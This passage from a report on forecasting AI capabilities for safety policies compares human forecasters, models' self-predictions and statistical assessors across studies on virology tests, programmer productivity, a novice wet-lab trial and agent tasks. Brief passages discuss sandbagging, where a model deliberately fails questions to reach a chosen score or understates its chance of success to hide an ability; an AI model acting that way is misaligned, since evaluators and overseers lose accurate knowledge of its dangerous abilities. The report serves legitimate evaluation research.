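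The August announcement about Astra is the best evidence against the more cynical explanation. OpenAI announced its conclusion within a day of reaching it, before the new safeguards were ready, and paused some of its own work as a result. But the company had suffered a serious security incident shortly before, so understating the danger would also have been unusually risky for its reputation.

Developers sometimes have reasons to give high ratings. Calling a model "our first model that hits 'high'" advertises it to customers who want a capable coding model. And once a developer has built safeguards for one model, applying them to the next takes little extra work, so it can keep treating every new model as High without finding out whether any of them is. A precautionary rating is then less informative about each successive model. A rating like Astra's is more informative, because OpenAI had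 a strong reason to avoid it.

The developer also writes the thresholds. When Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in 2026, readers noticed that its threshold for AI research could mean either doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Productivity could double while progress sped up much less if a shortage of computing power still delayed experiments. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 and said that the substance had not significantly changed.

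## Who or what predicts an existing model's abilities best?

Researchers have checked many predictions about existing models, but few concerned the dangerous abilities that worry developers most. The predictions came from people, from the models themselves, and from statistical programs trained on a model's earlier results. No study has compared all three on the same questions, so any ranking of them is rough.

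### A guessing game about GPT-4

In August 2023 the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini published an online game called *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023). Players saw 28 questions and estimated how likely GPT-4, as OpenAI first released it, was to answer each one correctly. The tasks included naming the capital of France, finding the best move in a game of chess and drawing the American flag. The game graded these estimates with the logarithmic score, on which lower is better.

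Across the 28 questions in Carlini's results, players' average loss was 1.40, worse than the 0.69 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The average player beat 0.69 on only two questions, the capital of France and a calculus problem.

A few very confident mistakes can produce a figure like that. A player who assigns a probability of 0.1% to the correct outcome loses 6.9 on that question. If 80 of 100 players assign 99.9% to the correct outcome and the other 20 assign it 0.1%, the average loss is 1.38.

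Carlini also asked readers to send in questions "that reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses". Even a well-calibrated person would look overconfident on such a set, because it favours questions where the less likely outcome happened. The game is therefore weak evidence of how well people predict ordinary tasks. It is better evidence that people should move their predictions towards 50% when they suspect that someone chose a question to catch them out.

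### A virology test

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. One question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

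Most participants expected AI to match the top team after 2030. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test and did better than 94% of expert virologists.

The institute presents this as experts underestimating current models, but it also says that some of the abilities arrived in the months after the survey, so the answers were partly forecasts. Someone who knew exactly what every model could do on the day of the survey could still have given too late a date by underestimating how fast developers would improve them. But an error of five years or more suggests that most participants also thought the existing models were far from having these abilities.

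The mistake mattered by the participants' own estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Most of them expected AI to do so only after 2030, but a model had already done it by the time the study came out.

### Programmers who expected to be faster

In METR's productivity trial, people made the opposite mistake. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial of 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude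 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. On average, 34 economists predicted 39% and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. After finishing the study, the programmers still believed that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%. This error is partly why METR distrusted Anthropic's survey of its own staff.

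The same programmers were quite good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between their predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Like Tester B in the earlier example, they sorted cases well but were badly wrong about the overall level.

The trial measured how much the models helped in ordinary use, which may be far below what they could do. Becker and colleagues note that the programmers had the models generate relatively few tokens, and that better prompting, scaffolds or fine-tuning might have sped up their work. The experts may therefore have misjudged how people would use the models more than they misjudged the models' abilities.

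A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. In its February update, METR (2026) reports that ten programmers from the original study took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

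These results add some evidence that programmers know which tasks AI helps with. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The results don't show that the 2025 forecasts were right, because those forecasts were about older models.

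### Novices in a laboratory

The forecasts most similar to the claims in this report were about a biology trial. The models already existed, and the question set a task, a deadline and a pass mark. In the trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory work related to reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy.

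The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. The table gives the median predictions from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) and the success rates that Active Site assumed when planning the trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
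|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five of the 76 people in the internet-only group succeeded, as did about four of the 77 with AI, so luck could have affected the results a good deal. If the true rate for the internet-only group had been 12%, the median forecast, five or fewer people would have succeeded about 9% of the time, which is not very surprising. But if the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about one in 280. Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI.

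Some of that error came from overestimating novices. The virologists thought that 30% would succeed without any AI, more than four times the actual figure. According to the trial's paper, the protocols proved much harder for beginners than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. The trial also found signs that AI helped people get further through the steps, which an all-or-nothing measure misses, so the 5.2% figure is poor evidence that the models were no help.

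There is only weak evidence that good forecasters beat specialists. When Parry and colleagues resampled the answers, superforecasters were closest and virologists furthest off in more than 75% of cases, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In the institute's earlier study, the generalists had also expected the AI abilities to take until about 2030.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. That was far below their first answer and very close to the result they had just seen. If the newer models are much better at teaching, the new prediction may be too low.

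People thus underestimated a model on a written test and overestimated models' practical usefulness in two trials. Perhaps they find it hard to judge how much of a high test score carries over to real work, but three studies are too few to establish that. The studies do rule out a simple correction, such as raising every expert's estimate on the grounds that experts underrate AI, because it would have improved the virology forecasts but made both sets of trial forecasts worse.

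### Asking the model about itself

A tester can also ask a model for the probability that it will succeed, but the answer depends on whether the tester is asking about one particular answer or about the model's ability to solve the problem. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem correctly in 30 attempts out of 100. Its probability of solving the problem should be put at 30%, even though someone who can see that a particular answer is right should be almost certain of that answer.

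Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call accuracy about a single answer response calibration and accuracy about the model's chance of success capability calibration. If μ is the true success rate on a problem and s is the stated probability, the expected Brier score against a single answer is:

(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

Capability calibration uses only the first term. For the problem above, a model's estimate of 30% scores a perfect 0 on capability calibration but averages 0.21 when scored against single answers. The 0.21 comes from random sampling, and no one could avoid it without seeing the answer first.

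"Capability" here means only μ, the model's success rate with a fixed prompt and fixed settings. If a model succeeds 30% of the time without a calculator and would succeed 90% of the time with one, the correct prediction without the calculator is still 30%. A model's predictions could therefore be perfectly calibrated and reveal nothing about its latent capabilities.

Knowing μ does help predict the effect of repeated attempts. A tester who saw one wrong answer and assumed the model could not solve the problem would predict a 0% chance of success for any number of attempts. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 64 attempts at a set of mathematics problems with the open model Qwen3-8B. Predictions based on whether one answer was right had an average squared error of 0.154. Predictions from a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity before it answers, had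 an error of 0.013.

They then tested several ways of getting such estimates from three fairly small open models on seven sets of ordinary questions. They sampled 100 answers to each question to measure the success rate. When gpt-oss-20b output a number directly, its Brier scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.19, compared with 0.24 to 0.32 for random numbers. Qwen3-8B's direct estimates were worse than random numbers on three of the seven.

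A correction fitted to past results fixed most of that. On a set of obscure factual questions, it cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.467 to 0.027. The model probably got nearly all of these questions wrong after predicting that it could answer them, so the correction mainly had to give low numbers. The probe was generally the best method for Qwen3-8B and another model, while stated numbers worked best for gpt-oss-20b. A tester can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

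### Overconfident agents

Agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps using software tools, are closer to the dangerous abilities in developers' policies. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

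In a second experiment, the model received nine offers of work in a row. For each task it accepted, it earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. Even after repeated failures, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%. But Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became choosier and earned considerably more, mainly by turning down more work.

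In the third experiment, ten models updated their estimates after every step of 499 software repair tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Barkan and colleagues did not test dangerous tasks, but they point out that a model sandbagging to reach a particular mediocre score has to predict which questions it would otherwise get right. If it overestimates its ability, it will deliberately fail too many questions and score below its target, which testers may be able to notice.

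More recent models are also overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks such as repairing code and configuring systems, then gave each model 32 attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 is a large open model, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device. The table covers an easier and a harder set of tasks. Each stated probability is the model's success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

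| Model | Tasks | Average probability stated | Success rate per attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Easier | 86% | 73% | 92% |
| Tmax-9B | Easier | 77% | 55% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Easier | 80% | 42% | 85% |
| Tmax-9B | Harder | 56% | 32% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Harder | 63% | 22% | 56% |

All the models were overconfident about a single attempt. But in four of the five rows, the stated probability was lower than the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Most of these estimates would therefore slightly understate the risk from an attacker who can try 32 times. This isn't the models' failure, because the researchers did not ask them about 32 attempts.

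The averages also hide large errors on individual tasks. Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success on one task at 88% and failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 gave the same estimate and succeeded 26 times.

GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier tasks was 0.21. It solved 73% of them, and predicting 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20. The small models did worse against this baseline, scoring about 0.30 and 0.40 when a constant prediction would have scored about 0.25 and 0.24. A tester who already has some results would do better to use the model's average success rate than its own prediction for each task.

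### Rating what each task demands

An assessor is a separate program that learns from a model's past results to predict whether the model will succeed on new tasks. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) built assessors that use ratings of what each task requires. They wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to 5 or more, that cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual the question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of a five-person panel. A further rating recorded how easy the answer was to guess.

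A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, one version of DeepSeek's R1 had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, demand levels of 2 and 1 on these scales, and the model got 90.5% of them right. Questions in a set of hard Olympiad problems demand levels of about 4 or 5, and it got 13.3% right. Measurement layouts work on the same principle, but an expert has to design one for each kind of task.

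For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor that uses a question's 19 ratings to predict the model's probability of success. They measured how well each assessor separated successes from failures using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into groups and averaging the gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

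| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 4 points |

A Llama model fine-tuned to predict success directly from the questions' text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. It took 300 hours on one graphics chip for each model under test, while the ratings-based assessor took four seconds. The ratings seem to capture difficulty more generally than the questions' wording does.

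In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the assessors' accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training questions, especially a shortage of very hard ones. The best models still succeeded fairly often even on questions rated at level 5, so their assessors were trained on few clear failures. This weakness matters for predicting abilities at the limit of what a strong model can do. None of the 15 models was newer than early 2025, and the questions hardly tested long tasks with tools.

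### Predicting agents

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply item response theory to coding agents, and add a feature that matters for elicitation. They split an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − model ability − scaffold ability))

One method estimates a new task's difficulty from its description, the existing code, the correct solution and the tests. If a model has an ability of 1, its scaffold has an ability of 0 and the task has a difficulty of 3, the predicted chance of success is 12%. If other models' results show that a second scaffold has an ability of 1.5, the prediction for this model with the second scaffold rises to 38%, before anyone has tried the two together.

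The method's predictions beat a simple baseline, both for new pairings of models and scaffolds and for benchmarks that the researchers had left out. But it can't predict results for a scaffold that nobody has used yet, and it assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally. That assumption can be very wrong. Project Naptime's tools greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores but barely raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

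Ge and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, which can overstate how well a predictor of this kind works. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) show why in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.72. This came entirely from information about which agents were strong, since strong agents account for more of the successes. A predictor that used only each benchmark's average difficulty reached 0.81, although it could not distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

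Each of Zhou and colleagues' assessors covers a single model, so they avoid the first problem, but the second may still raise their scores. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic, so an assessor could get a respectable AUROC just by identifying which benchmark a question resembled.

Krsteski and Meyer tested how well a predictor could rank the tasks within a benchmark by difficulty. Their best predictor combined descriptions of the tasks with measures of how uncertain several language models were when reading a written attempt to reason through each task. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when it did not. If difficulties follow a bell curve, the predictor would pick the harder of two tasks about 64% of the time in the first case and 58% in the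 second, compared with 50% for guessing.

On new kinds of agent tasks, a statistical predictor predicts results only slightly better than someone who has never looked at the tasks. But Krsteski and Meyer estimate that it uses about 25 times fewer tokens than running ten agents on each task.

### Choosing a predictor

Assessors have the best record on ordinary questions like those a model has already attempted. Their calibration error is one or two points, while models judging themselves on agent tasks are overconfident by 13 points or more, although agent tasks are harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues also argue that a model's own uncertainty is no better a guide than an external assessor. The probes that Yang and colleagues tested share features with both methods, since they are trained on past results but use the model's internal activity as input.

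An assessor can't be trained without similar earlier results. There weren't hundreds of earlier laboratory trials with novices to train one on, so Active Site had to rely on people's forecasts. The best available estimate was the superforecasters' 16%, which was three times too high.

The next table sorts the studies by how close the abilities they examined are to those that safety policies cover. The last column shows whether each study tested predictions of what a model could do with more than ordinary elicitation.

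| Study | Subject of the prediction | Dangerous ability? | Stronger elicitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Answers to 28 varied questions | No | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Date of a virology test result | Yes, on a written test | No |
| Becker and colleagues | Time saved by programmers | No | No |
| Parry and colleagues | Novices' success in a laboratory | Closely related skills | Some safeguards removed |
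| Yang and colleagues | Success rates on exam-style questions | No | More attempts |
| Barkan and colleagues | Success at programming | No | No |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Success on command-line tasks | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Success on new exam-style questions | No | No |
| Ge and colleagues | Success of coding agents | No | New pairings of known models and scaffolds |
| Krsteski and Meyer | Difficulty of agent tasks | A few cybersecurity tasks | No |

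Only the two biology studies bear directly on dangerous abilities, and both relied on people for their predictions. Neither study had anyone predict what a model would do after a determined team had spent months working on it and then compare the prediction with the result.

The statistical methods have a weakness here because they learn from earlier test results. If a model failed every hacking task because it had too few tokens, an assessor will learn that it fails hacking tasks. The assessor will be well calibrated on every later test with the same token limit, but wrong as soon as someone raises it. If a model refused all virology questions, the assessor will likewise learn that it can't answer them. Asking the model may not help either, since a model hiding an ability could also understate its chance of success.

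Very small probabilities are also hard to assess. An assessor whose predictions are off by an average of four percentage points, as they are on new benchmarks, can't reliably tell whether a model is above or below the 2% break-even point in the safeguards example.

An assessor could still help testers decide which results to investigate. Krsteski and Meyer examine tasks that turn out much harder or easier than predicted, because a surprising failure may come from a broken test and a surprising success from a task the model saw in training. A surprising failure may also result from poor elicitation. If a model with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning keeps failing tasks that demand only level 2 in it and little of any other ability, testers should retry those tasks with better prompts and tools before concluding that the model can't do them.

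Of the three, only people have an obvious way to account for untried methods. A security specialist can reason that a debugger would probably get a model past the point where it kept failing, even if no one has tried giving it one. No one has tested whether specialists are good at this, and the two trials suggest that they can badly misjudge what a model adds in practice.

The lottery described earlier, which picks twenty of 200 claims for full attempts, would allow a fair comparison. Specialists, superforecasters, the model itself and an assessor could each give a probability for all 200 claims before the draw. Twenty results would be too few to show which of two good predictors is better, but enough to reveal an error as large as the virologists'. If a group said 40% for every claim and only 5% were true, it would expect eight successes in the twenty attempts and see about one.
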